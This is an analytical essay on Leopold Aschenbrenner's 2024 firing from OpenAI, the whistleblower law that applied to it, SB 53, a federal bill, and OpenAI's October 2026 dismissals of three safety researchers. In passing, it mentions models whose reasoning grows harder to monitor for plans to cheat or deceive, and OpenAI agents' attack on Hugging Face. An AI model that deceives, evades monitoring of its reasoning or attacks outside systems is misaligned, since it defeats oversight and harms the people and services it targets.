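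California's rule would help him more if a court believed only his vaguer statement, that the memo was "a major reason" for his firing. The court might then be unable to tell whether OpenAI would have fired him over the document alone. That doubt would defeat his claim if he had to prove but-for cause, but he would win in California because OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him anyway.

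OpenAI's best defense would be evidence of how it treated other people who leaked. It fired Pavel Izmailov at the same time, also accused of leaking. If he had no earlier warning and had shared something comparable, OpenAI could argue that it fires people for a first leak, regardless of what anyone told Aschenbrenner. Nobody has said publicly whether Izmailov had been warned or whether what he shared was comparable.

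OpenAI could also cite the HR warning as an independent reason for firing him. If the warning was for telling directors about a problem that the law let him report, it was unlawful too, and the company could hardly rely on it. If it was for his manner, OpenAI would be in a stronger position. Under Kruger, an employee still has to prove retaliatory intent. A manager who simply counted warnings might not have meant to punish him for anything he told the board, though the person who issued the warning might have.

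### Whether the law protected the memo

Section 1102.5 covers information that an employee has "reasonable cause to believe" reveals a violation of a law or regulation. Employees can report it to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The leaders who first read the memo would qualify as recipients. Directors aren't usually employees, but a board that could remove the chief executive presumably had authority over a researcher.

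Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024) also bars employers from enforcing a policy that prevents employees from making these reports. A formal warning for going to the board looks a lot like enforcing such a policy.

But all of this depends on a violation of the law. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide by the legal think tank LawAI, the statute's most important gap is that it doesn't protect people who report serious risks when nobody has broken a law. In 2023 no American law seems to have set a standard for how well AI companies had to protect their model weights or research methods. OpenAI's security commitments to the White House that year were voluntary.

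Aschenbrenner could argue that the memo reported some other violation. Companies have legal duties to protect customers' personal data, and a company that misled its investors about security might have broken securities law. If the memo raised a concern like this, he would have a case even if he was mistaken, because the statute requires only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation. But he told Patel that the memo warned about the theft of weights and algorithmic secrets, which would be a crime against OpenAI. He hasn't said he thought the company itself was committing a crime.

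Aschenbrenner might also rely on judge-made law. LawAI explains that courts typically forbid employers to fire people for reasons that violate clearly established public policy, and that whistleblowing often qualifies for this protection when it makes the public safer. It is hard to predict which cases will succeed. Aschenbrenner could argue that the laws against economic espionage prove that the public wants it prevented. OpenAI would reply that those laws apply to thieves, not to the companies they steal from.

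So the memo was probably unprotected in April 2024, unless it contained something Aschenbrenner hasn't mentioned. If so, OpenAI could have openly fired him for the memo without breaking the whistleblower law. This slightly weakens the suspicion that the company used the leak as legal cover, because it may not have needed any. A cautious lawyer would still have preferred to cite the leak, since no one could be sure how a court would treat the memo, and firing someone for warning the board looks terrible even when it is legal.

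### The document he sent outside

The brainstorming document raises an easier legal question, because the law doesn't protect disclosures to private outsiders. Nolan quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, on this point. Writing in October 2026 about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Bullock said that disclosure to an outside safety organisation "is not protected by any law that I'm aware of", and that he thought it probably shouldn't be. He added that this didn't make the firings right, and that he had no firm view on them yet.

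As far as anyone knows, the three outside researchers who received Aschenbrenner's document were private individuals, so the same rule would apply. By his own account, he shared it to get feedback on his ideas, not to blow the whistle.

Trade secret law wouldn't protect Aschenbrenner. Since 2016, LawAI explains, people have had immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Sending a Google Doc to researchers doesn't qualify. But OpenAI might have struggled to sue him over the planning date in the document, because information is a trade secret only if its secrecy makes it valuable, and the company had already published a similar date. An at-will employer can still fire someone for sharing a document that contains no trade secrets.

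Even so, if the law protected the memo, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him for the document alone to defeat a claim based on the memo.

### Whether he sued

It isn't clear whether Aschenbrenner ever brought a legal claim. Thezvi mentioned none in June 2024, and wrote that Aschenbrenner "really should consult a lawyer". If his contract required private arbitration, as many employment contracts do, a claim could have stayed private.

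Employees generally have three years to sue under section 1102.5, which would give Aschenbrenner until about April 2027. Outsiders could learn much more from a lawsuit than from his interview, because OpenAI would probably have to hand over the memo, any written warning and the messages in which managers discussed firing him. But he might spend years in court and then lose because a judge decides that the law never protected the memo, and he may have preferred to spend that time running his investment firm.

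### The same memo under SB 53

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026 (California Workplace Law Blog, *Senate Bill 53*, 2025), so it doesn't apply to a dismissal in 2024. But a researcher who wrote the same memo today would have some new arguments under it.

One is that the company's conduct poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

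Theft could fit this definition, because the definition covers how a company stores its models. If thieves could use badly guarded weights to make a biological weapon, the bad storage would be part of the danger. But most of what Aschenbrenner feared isn't among the harms it lists. A Chinese company catching up by using stolen methods wouldn't in itself cause deaths, and the law doesn't count a fall in equity value as lost property. Government hackers' use of a stolen model would also fall outside the definition, because the model would be acting under human supervision.

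The date of the warning matters too. In 2023 Aschenbrenner thought the theft of GPT-4's weights wouldn't matter much, so he could hardly have called it a specific and substantial danger. Someone warning about Astra in 2026 could cite OpenAI's own findings about Astra's hacking abilities.

Only a "covered employee" can make this argument, meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include access to model weights that leads to injury or loss of property. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a court might include anyone who works on information security, or only some members of a safety team. Someone researching how to control very capable AI would probably qualify under the broader reading. Under the narrower one, OpenAI could say that his job was research and that others managed the risks.

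The other new argument is probably more useful, because any employee can make it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework covering their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights", and to comply with it. A company that breaks its published security promises is therefore breaking the law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports that to a manager or the government. If engineers could bypass OpenAI's access controls today, as William Saunders says hundreds once could, and OpenAI had promised in its framework to prevent this, any of those engineers could report it.

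Aschenbrenner would have to rewrite his memo to use this protection. OpenAI's current framework doesn't promise to stop attacks by states and doesn't mention research methods, so the company could keep every promise in it and still deserve his criticism. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, so an unreported break-in wouldn't help him much either.

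SB 53 might have made more difference to how his warning reached the board. Large developers must now let covered employees report these dangers and violations anonymously within the company, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Aschenbrenner says HR warned him for sharing the memo with directors. If the memo had qualified under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to share it with them itself.

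If OpenAI fired him anyway, he would have the same favourable rule on causation as under section 1102.6. A court could also order temporary relief while his case went on, but it couldn't stop OpenAI from disciplining him for unrelated conduct, and OpenAI would say the leak was unrelated. According to LawAI, the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation. That is too little to deter OpenAI much, so most of the deterrence would have to come from the threat of a lawsuit.

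### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fit the memo much better. Grassley introduced it in the Senate in May 2025 with senators from both parties, including Brian Schatz, who had led the 2024 letter to Altman. It would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability", which it defines as any security failure that could allow someone, "including a foreign entity", to acquire advanced AI by theft or other means.

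This nearly describes Aschenbrenner's memo. He would need only a reasonable belief that OpenAI had such a weakness, and wouldn't have to find a violation of law or predict 50 deaths. He also wouldn't have to persuade a court that AGI was coming in 2027, because the bill covers any system comparable to the best of its time, and GPT-4 easily met that standard in 2023.

His warnings about algorithmic secrets are less certain to qualify. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) says the bill covers weaknesses that could expose either weights or algorithmic secrets. The bill's own text refers to the theft of an AI "system", which it defines as software, data systems and similar tools. Training code probably counts, but a research idea that a departing employee remembers may not. This might not matter to him, since the memo reportedly covered weights as well.

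OpenAI might also dispute whether the directors were the right people to tell, because they sat on the board of a non-profit that controlled the company. The bill protects reports to a supervisor "at the employer", or to someone else "working for the employer" who has the power to act. A court would probably accept the directors, since it would be strange for the law to protect a complaint to a middle manager but not one to the board. The drafters could easily make this clear.

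The bill takes its causation rules from an aviation safety law, which also uses the contributing-factor test. An employee who won would get his job back with the seniority he would otherwise have had, and twice his lost pay. For someone fired shortly before his vesting cliff, the seniority could be worth more than the pay. But Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, warn that it's unclear whether the bill would stop a company from using equity to punish people, and they want Congress to add a sentence making clear that it would.

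The bill has stalled. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, lists no action since the bill was referred to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of a vote. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). It isn't clear whether either version includes the amendment.

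### The risk of protecting careless disclosure

A broad whistleblower law inspired by cases like Aschenbrenner's could make the theft he worried about easier. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, companies could get their competitors' weights and algorithmic secrets just by hiring the right employees. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help a foreign government reproduce it.

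Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made a similar objection in June 2024 to an open letter in which current and former AI company employees asked for a "right to warn" the public. The signers asked companies not to punish people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. Achiam replied, in a post that thezvi quotes, that such disclosures could be "outright dangerous" and that the letter would in effect let safety staff make them whenever they saw fit. He thought it would have been enough to ask for freedom to discuss risks without sharing confidential material. Even thezvi, who usually criticizes OpenAI, wrote that this part of the letter was "asking a lot".

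Bullock and Arnold reply that the federal bill doesn't go nearly that far. It protects people who report to officials or inside the company, but not those who go to the media or watchdog groups. Under a law like this, OpenAI couldn't have fired Aschenbrenner for giving the memo to directors, but it could have fired him for sending the brainstorming document to three outsiders. Achiam's objection is a good reason to keep that distinction, but it doesn't justify leaving the memo unprotected.

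The reply is less convincing about what happens once a report leaves the company. The bill would let an employee describe an unfixed weakness to any member of Congress, and congressional offices don't have a reputation for keeping out foreign intelligence services. LawAI's own guide recommended a formal reporting channel, ideally run by an agency experienced in handling sensitive AI security information, but the bill doesn't create one.

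## Other dismissals and departures at OpenAI

OpenAI has fired at least four other people who had worked on AI safety, accusing them of leaking or mishandling information. It fired Pavel Izmailov at the same time as Aschenbrenner, in April 2024, and Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026. As far as anyone knows, none of the four had warned the company about theft by governments. If OpenAI fires safety researchers for sharing information whether or not they have written a memo like Aschenbrenner's, the memo is less needed to explain his dismissal.

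### Pavel Izmailov

Izmailov's case should be the best comparison, because the charge and the timing were the same, but the public knows almost nothing about it. Aschenbrenner later described the document that OpenAI held against him, but Izmailov doesn't seem to have given his own account.

If the information Izmailov shared was as slight as the brainstorming document, that would help OpenAI's case, as it would in court. But if he gave away an unpublished research method, OpenAI punished Aschenbrenner just as severely for a much smaller offence, and the earlier HR warning would be the obvious reason.

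Revenge for the board crisis is a less plausible explanation for Izmailov's dismissal than for Aschenbrenner's, because The Information's headline described only one of them, Aschenbrenner, as an ally of Sutskever. But Izmailov had spent time on the safety team, so managers may have associated both men with the same faction.

### The employees who hadn't signed

According to thezvi, a "huge portion" of the few employees who hadn't signed the letter calling for Altman's return had left by June 2024. He thought that people who disagreed with the company's direction had at best felt unwelcome and at worst faced retaliation from OpenAI. If OpenAI did retaliate, many of the signers probably signed to protect themselves, and the number of signatures is weak evidence of how much support Altman had.

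About eight holdouts are too few to show a pattern. They also didn't all leave in the same way, since OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner but Leike resigned. Safety staff were leaving in large numbers anyway. Fortune (2024) reported in October that around half of them had left in the few months up to August 2024. Nearly everyone at the company had signed the letter, so many of those who left had presumably signed it too. Refusing to sign may mostly have reflected how unhappy somebody already was.

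Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that he suspected many of the others shared his reasons. He thought OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and unprepared for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what could be published.

### The exit agreements

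In 2023 Kokotajlo told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against AI's risks. He says Altman claimed to agree but little changed. When he left, he refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticising the company, although he understood that he would lose his vested equity within 60 days if he didn't sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the money. OpenAI later restored his equity.

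Another former employee, Jacob Hilton, described a similar threat in the agreements people signed when they joined. OpenAI could take back vested equity from anyone it fired for "cause", which included a breach of confidentiality. A long-serving researcher accused of leaking could therefore lose several years' worth of shares. The clause did not affect Aschenbrenner, who had no vested equity yet.

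OpenAI withdrew these threats in May 2024, after the exit documents became public. It emailed former employees, releasing some from their promise not to criticise the company and telling others only that it "does not intend to enforce" the promise. Jeremy Schlatter, who had left years earlier, was released but noticed that another clause still stopped him from revealing that the promise had ever existed, so he wrote to HR for permission to mention it.

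Kelsey Piper, who had reported on the agreements, was confident that OpenAI had released almost everybody from them. The one exception she knew of was for people whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them, and she said that Sutskever was one of these people. Sutskever led Aschenbrenner's team and is one of the people most likely to know why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, so his agreement may be part of the reason he hasn't said.

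Former employees could still have other reasons to keep quiet. CNBC, as quoted by thezvi, reported that in at least two share sales OpenAI had let current employees sell up to $10 million of their shares but capped former employees at $2 million. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thought that the promises not to criticise had mattered less than AI companies' informal powers over critics. For example, a company could be "stricter about enforcing confidentiality policies with you". Aschenbrenner says something very similar happened to him, and withdrawing the exit agreements did nothing to prevent such enforcement.

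The agreements also make it harder to find out what happened to people who left before May 2024. William Saunders resigned that February and answered "no comment" when asked why. Later that year, he told the Senate that engineers could easily have stolen GPT-4.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, the day Patel announced his interview with Aschenbrenner, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published the "right to warn" letter. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously. They argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account. They asked the companies for four commitments:

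1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. To give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let employees raise concerns openly with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
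4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The third commitment would have protected Aschenbrenner's security memo, because it covers concerns that employees take to the board. It might also have covered the brainstorming document, if the three outside researchers counted as an independent organisation and the document contained no trade secrets. The fourth wouldn't have applied, since he hadn't made anything public before OpenAI fired him.

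The letter's fourth principle caused most of the argument. Joshua Achiam thought it would permit dangerous disclosures. He also believed the letter threatened an informal bargain in which AI companies let their researchers talk publicly about catastrophe as much as they liked, as long as they didn't share confidential information. "Just one red line: don't break trust!" he wrote. He expected product teams to stop inviting anyone who reserved the right to share such information. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues invited her to discuss launches even though she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

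Achiam's bargain is probably the most sympathetic way to describe Aschenbrenner's dismissal. On that view, he could complain about security as often as he wanted, and lost his job only because he broke the one rule everybody knew about, which was not to disclose information to outsiders. But if HR warned him for sharing a memo with the board, which disclosed nothing to outsiders, OpenAI had at least one more rule than Achiam thought.

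OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held said the company agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". In the statement that thezvi quotes, she made no promises about the four commitments.

### The firings of October 2026

The next public dispute over a leak began with an article in The Information on 1 September 2026 about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, the design improves the model's performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it to catch models that plan to cheat or deceive. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to find the source.

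Korbak, Wang and Balesni had all worked on this problem. Before joining OpenAI, they and others from across the industry had started a position paper on keeping models' reasoning readable. At OpenAI, Korbak studied why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep it readable. Wang helped lead the programme that produced OpenAI's safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

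In September OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the team found conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research, in which somebody had turned on disappearing messages. OpenAI suspected the three of passing Greenblatt details of its model designs and fired them on 1 October.

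Someone leaking secrets would want messages to disappear, but so would many people who value their privacy. The setting also deletes the best evidence for either side. OpenAI could still read the document Aschenbrenner had shared, but in the 2026 case it may be relying partly on messages that nobody can now read.

OpenAI had some reason to be nervous. Free Press Journal reports that a few weeks earlier, police had arrested a Saudi engineer at the company for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. The three researchers had no reported connection with him, but after such an arrest, most companies would investigate a leak more aggressively than OpenAI seems to have done in 2024.

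### What OpenAI said and what the three say it told them

In its first statement, on 1 October, OpenAI accused the researchers of violating its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, Nolan reports. On 9 October it called the matter a "breach of trust" and wrote that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press. In a post quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), it said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies". The company did not say in any of these statements what information it meant or who had received it.

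Each of the three describes a different reason:

- **Korbak** says that OpenAI's head of safety told him they no longer trusted him, and that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Wang** says the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the three, she had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
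- **Balesni** says OpenAI dismissed him for "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations".

Wang's account fits the word "accessing" in OpenAI's first statement and does not involve sharing information outside the company. Korbak's account is harder to compare with OpenAI's position. Forlini writes that OpenAI did not link the firings to METR, but that does not mean OpenAI denied what Korbak says it told him. "The way" he communicated is also ambiguous. OpenAI may have accepted that he had to talk to METR but objected to which app he used or how much he revealed.

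On 8 October the three sent a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI and published it. Korbak and colleagues denied being the source for The Information's article and said they didn't know who was. They made a decent argument for this, saying the article had damaged their own efforts to agree limits with other companies on models that nobody can monitor. Their denial addresses the suspicion that started the investigation, but OpenAI has not accused them of talking to The Information in any of its published statements.

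They also wrote that colleagues were spreading rumours about "a shared board-level memo", which OpenAI had never raised with them. They said the rumours rested on a mistaken assumption. Nothing they wrote suggests that the memo was a security warning like Aschenbrenner's.

The rest of the letter asks OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable, to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups, and to keep its promises to outside evaluators. On 12 September, less than three weeks before the firings, Altman had publicly promised to give such evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to retreat from that promise.

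OpenAI answered the letter with the public statement and an internal memo to staff, so employees may have heard more about the reasons than everyone else. But Wang says the message employees received was that anyone who raises concerns "could be next".

### The response in Congress

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said on the day of the firings that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". In August he had led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security failures, and he found both companies' replies inadequate, according to his *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

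On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman with 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and why OpenAI considered this a reason to fire them. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to continue a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until there was independent oversight. They set a deadline of 13 November, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI has answered.

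The members of Congress also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, including people who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. Aschenbrenner would say that he was fired for this reason. OpenAI could leave him out of its answer without contradicting itself, because the question lets the company rely on its own view of why it fired someone, and it has said since 2024 that his concerns did not lead to his departure. The members would have learned more by asking OpenAI to name everyone it had fired for leaking and to say whether each had previously complained about safety or security.

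### The cases side by side

The table includes Kokotajlo, who resigned, because he took a serious concern to OpenAI's chief executive and the company didn't fire him.

| Person | Concern raised | To whom | Stated ground | Outside sharing alleged | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, fired April 2024 | Security too weak to stop state theft | Colleagues, leadership and directors | Leaking, according to press reports | Brainstorming document, to three researchers | Whether the document was confidential; whether the memo contributed to the firing |
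| Izmailov, fired April 2024 | None known | None known | Leaking, according to The Information's source | Details unknown | Unknown |
| Kokotajlo, resigned April 2024 | Too little spent on safety | Altman | None; he resigned | None | Whether OpenAI acted on his concern |
| Korbak, fired October 2026 | Models' reasoning becoming harder to monitor | People inside OpenAI | Violating policies on sensitive information | Model designs, to Greenblatt; he also cites his contact with METR | Whether he shared anything confidential or broke any rule |
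| Wang, fired October 2026 | The same | People inside OpenAI | The same | Model designs, to Greenblatt | The same; also whether opening the executive's email was misconduct |
| Balesni, fired October 2026 | The same | People inside OpenAI, including directors and senior executives | The same | Model designs, to Greenblatt; he also cites talks with safety groups | Whether he shared anything confidential or broke any rule |

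Four of the five people OpenAI fired had worked with outside researchers on safety, and the fifth, Izmailov, had spent time on the safety team. Even fair enforcement of OpenAI's confidentiality rules could produce this suspicious-looking pattern, because safety researchers talk to outsiders much more than most employees do. Much of the expertise they need is in small non-profits and universities, so OpenAI would probably catch more of them than, say, billing engineers.

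The rules seem to have been unclear, or at least understood differently by different people. Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and both thought this was normal practice at OpenAI. According to the 2026 letter, internal policies on the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that the policies were clear. The limits were even less clear with Greenblatt, because OpenAI had itself invited his employer, Redwood Research, in for six days after the attack. A researcher could easily have thought that someone at Redwood was safe to talk to, though this wouldn't justify telling him everything.

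Aschenbrenner's dismissal had at least shown OpenAI that its staff and lawyers might disagree about what people could share. OpenAI then had more than two years to write rules that nobody could misunderstand. If it wrote them, the three should have known better, and publishing the rules would make OpenAI's case much stronger.

Investigators in both years also searched people's messages and documents. That makes the results weaker evidence of misconduct, because a thorough search of almost anyone's messages will find something a strict manager could object to. Thezvi thought that if a single brainstorming document was the worst OpenAI could find, Aschenbrenner had been far more careful than the typical AI company employee. In 2026, though, a newspaper-style exposé of a secret design had given OpenAI an obvious reason to search. Nobody has identified a comparable reason for the 2024 search.

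The information at stake was probably more valuable in 2026. A new model's design is an algorithmic secret, the kind Aschenbrenner wanted OpenAI to protect from China. If the three did reveal Astra's design, OpenAI has a far better case against them than it had against him for sharing a planning date. But the design was also the reason for their safety concern. An outside expert would find it hard to judge whether Astra's reasoning was readable without knowing something about how Astra worked, whereas Aschenbrenner could delete a reference to a future computing cluster and still get useful comments on his ideas.

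The 2026 cases don't depend on a warning about state theft, and none of the three people fired says that OpenAI had formally warned them for going to the board. Balesni says he discussed his work with directors and senior executives and understood that they supported it. The later firings therefore make it more plausible that OpenAI will dismiss safety researchers over outside contacts, but they do little to support Aschenbrenner's claim about the memo. If anything, they help OpenAI's case slightly, because they show that it fires people on such grounds even when no memo is involved.

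### The people who are missing

Five publicised dismissals can show that OpenAI fires people on this kind of charge, but not that raising a concern makes dismissal more likely. Testing that would require comparing the dismissal rate among employees who raised serious concerns with the rate among employees who shared similar information but never complained.

Employees who raise concerns and keep their jobs rarely make the news, but the House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, describes two. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, they warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. That was a poor response to a warning that turned out to be right, but Constantin doesn't report that OpenAI punished either employee.

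The three fired researchers mention a much larger group, the 394 OpenAI employees who signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Wang had coined the term "pacing". OpenAI plainly didn't fire all the signatories, but signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than giving directors a memo that makes your managers look bad, especially when the chief executive says similar things to the petition. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) pointed out that Altman says AI development needs to slow down.

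Some dismissals must be missing too. People who signed exit agreements before May 2024 couldn't easily complain, and others may have left quietly because they wanted another job in a small industry. Some publicly reported firings also don't fit in the table. For example, according to Tech Brew (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive. OpenAI's HR department presumably has records of most of these cases, but employees who had a security concern and decided not to write it down after seeing what happened to Aschenbrenner would be much harder to count.

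## What a dismissal can reveal about how leaders weigh warnings

Even if Aschenbrenner is right that OpenAI would have kept him if not for the security memo, his dismissal doesn't show that the company's leaders failed to take Chinese espionage seriously. Leaders can fire someone who keeps raising a threat even when they worry a great deal about it themselves, and they can also leave the author of a warning alone while thinking it is nonsense.

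### Belief, spending and discipline

Readers can easily confuse how likely OpenAI's leaders considered theft by a state with how much they would give up to prevent it, or with how they treated an employee who took the subject to the board.

A hypothetical security measure that costs $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of state theft from 40% to 30% would prevent one theft every ten years on average. It would be worth the money only if a theft did more than $300 million of damage. Aschenbrenner, who thought a lead in methods could be worth as much as having ten times as many chips, would have bought it. An executive who put the damage at $100 million would have refused, even if they agreed about how likely a theft was.

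At the time, there were respectable reasons to estimate that the damage would be fairly low. In the article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted, The New York Times wrote that studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found AI not significantly more dangerous than search engines. Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser, argued in the same article that people have a responsibility to take even fairly unlikely disasters seriously if the harm would be great. She could have made that argument while agreeing with a relaxed executive about the odds.

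Aschenbrenner's complaint was mostly about spending. He described to Patel a "cognitive dissonance" at OpenAI between believing in AGI and not taking some of its other implications seriously. Organisations often accept a warning without doing much about it. In *The good, the bad and the ugly*, Smith and Brown (2008) asked 139 whistleblowers from Australian public agencies what happened after they reported wrongdoing. The whistleblowers said the first investigation found wrongdoing in 63% of cases but led to effective action in only 19%.

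### Five explanations for the firing

Perhaps OpenAI's leaders discounted the threat. That fits the HR employee's alleged "racist" remark and Aschenbrenner's claim that leadership wouldn't fund basic measures. It fits less well with the reaction of the leaders who read the memo first, who mostly called it helpful, though that is easy to say to a junior colleague. It also doesn't explain the firing, because managers who find a memo alarmist can ignore it. They would have needed some further reason to fire its author.

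Leaders may have accepted that the threat was real but resented that he went to the board. That would explain why they received the memo warmly, then gave him a formal warning once directors had read it. It does not easily explain why months passed before the firing, or why he was promoted, if the promotion came after the warning. It is also odd that leaders who accepted the threat wouldn't pay for basic protection.

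Alternatively, leaders may have fired him because they doubted his loyalty after the board crisis. His refusal to sign the employee letter and the lawyer's alleged questions fit this explanation. But Leike hadn't signed either, and he still led the team when he resigned in May 2024. Aschenbrenner's promotion may also count against it. He says it came "just a few months" before April, which could put it after the crisis, when a company getting rid of doubters would have been unlikely to promote one. If loyalty was the reason, the firing reveals almost nothing about what leaders thought of the threat from Chinese spies.

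OpenAI may also have been sincerely enforcing its confidentiality rules. The firing would then have been a measure to protect algorithmic secrets, and some evidence that leaders took theft seriously. Izmailov's dismissal and the firings of October 2026 fit this explanation. The lawyer's alleged questions about loyalty don't fit it, and neither does the statement Aschenbrenner remembers, that he would have received only a warning if he hadn't already had one. A company can also be strict about leaks because it fears reporters and competitors, so leaders who weren't worried about Chinese intelligence might still have fired anyone who sent a document outside.

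A combination of these motives best fits the reported facts. The memo could have led to a warning, the crisis could have made managers wary of him, and the leak inquiry could then have given them an opportunity to dismiss him. The people involved may also have had different motives. An HR employee may have found the memo offensive, while a manager resented the board's questions and a lawyer cared only about the document.

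An explanation that combines several motives can fit almost any set of facts if there are enough motives to choose from. It is also never more probable than its least probable part. If there were a 50% chance that leaders resented Aschenbrenner for going to the board and an independent 50% chance that they doubted his loyalty, the chance of both would be 25%. The two were probably related, since a manager who already resented him would have found it easier to doubt his loyalty. The chance of both is therefore likely to be higher than 25%.

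### What happens to people who report problems

Studies of whistleblowers can help show how ordinary Aschenbrenner's story is. The worst outcomes for whistleblowers come from big corporate scandals. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) took shareholder lawsuits against large American companies and removed the weak ones, leaving 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed each fraud.

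Employees had done so in 27 cases, and in ten of those they stayed anonymous. In 14 of the other 17 cases (82%), the employee lost the job, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties. Not all 14 are what most people would call retaliation. One was a chief executive who resigned after forcing his company to reveal its problems, and another was a vice-president of HealthSouth who received a 27-month sentence.

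The study also leaves out many people like Aschenbrenner. Sherron Watkins, who warned Enron's chairman in an internal memo, isn't one of the 27, because Dyck and colleagues credit a Wall Street Journal article with starting that scandal.

They found wrongful-dismissal suits in 29% of the cases with a named employee, but couldn't tell whether companies had fired people for speaking up or people had spoken up because they were angry about being fired. Aschenbrenner's interview with Patel could have been revenge for his dismissal, but he was still working at OpenAI when he approached the board, so that couldn't have been.

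Surveys of ordinary employees find less retaliation. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023) covers 75,495 employees in 42 countries, surveyed through an online panel between August 2022 and January 2023. Its figures are medians across those countries: 65% of employees had seen misconduct in the past year, 72% of those had reported it, and 46% of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation.

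*Ethics at Work 2024* (2024), a newer Institute of Business Ethics survey of more than 12,000 workers in 16 countries, also found that 46% of those who spoke up experienced retaliation, according to IFSC News' *4 in 10 workplace whistleblowers have experienced retaliation* (2024).

The two surveys' results probably match partly by chance. Only 25% of the institute's respondents had noticed any misconduct, so the surveys can hardly have measured the same things. The institute also found that 71% of people were satisfied with the outcome of speaking up. If the same people answered both questions, at least 17% of them were satisfied despite experiencing retaliation, so some of the retaliation must have been fairly mild.

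These figures measure what employees perceive, and they fluctuate widely. In the United States, ECI's rate rose from 22% in 2013 to 44% in its *Global Workplace Survey* (2018). But companies upheld only 17% of retaliation cases in North America, according to JD Supra's *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures*, though a company investigating itself has an obvious reason to find nothing wrong.

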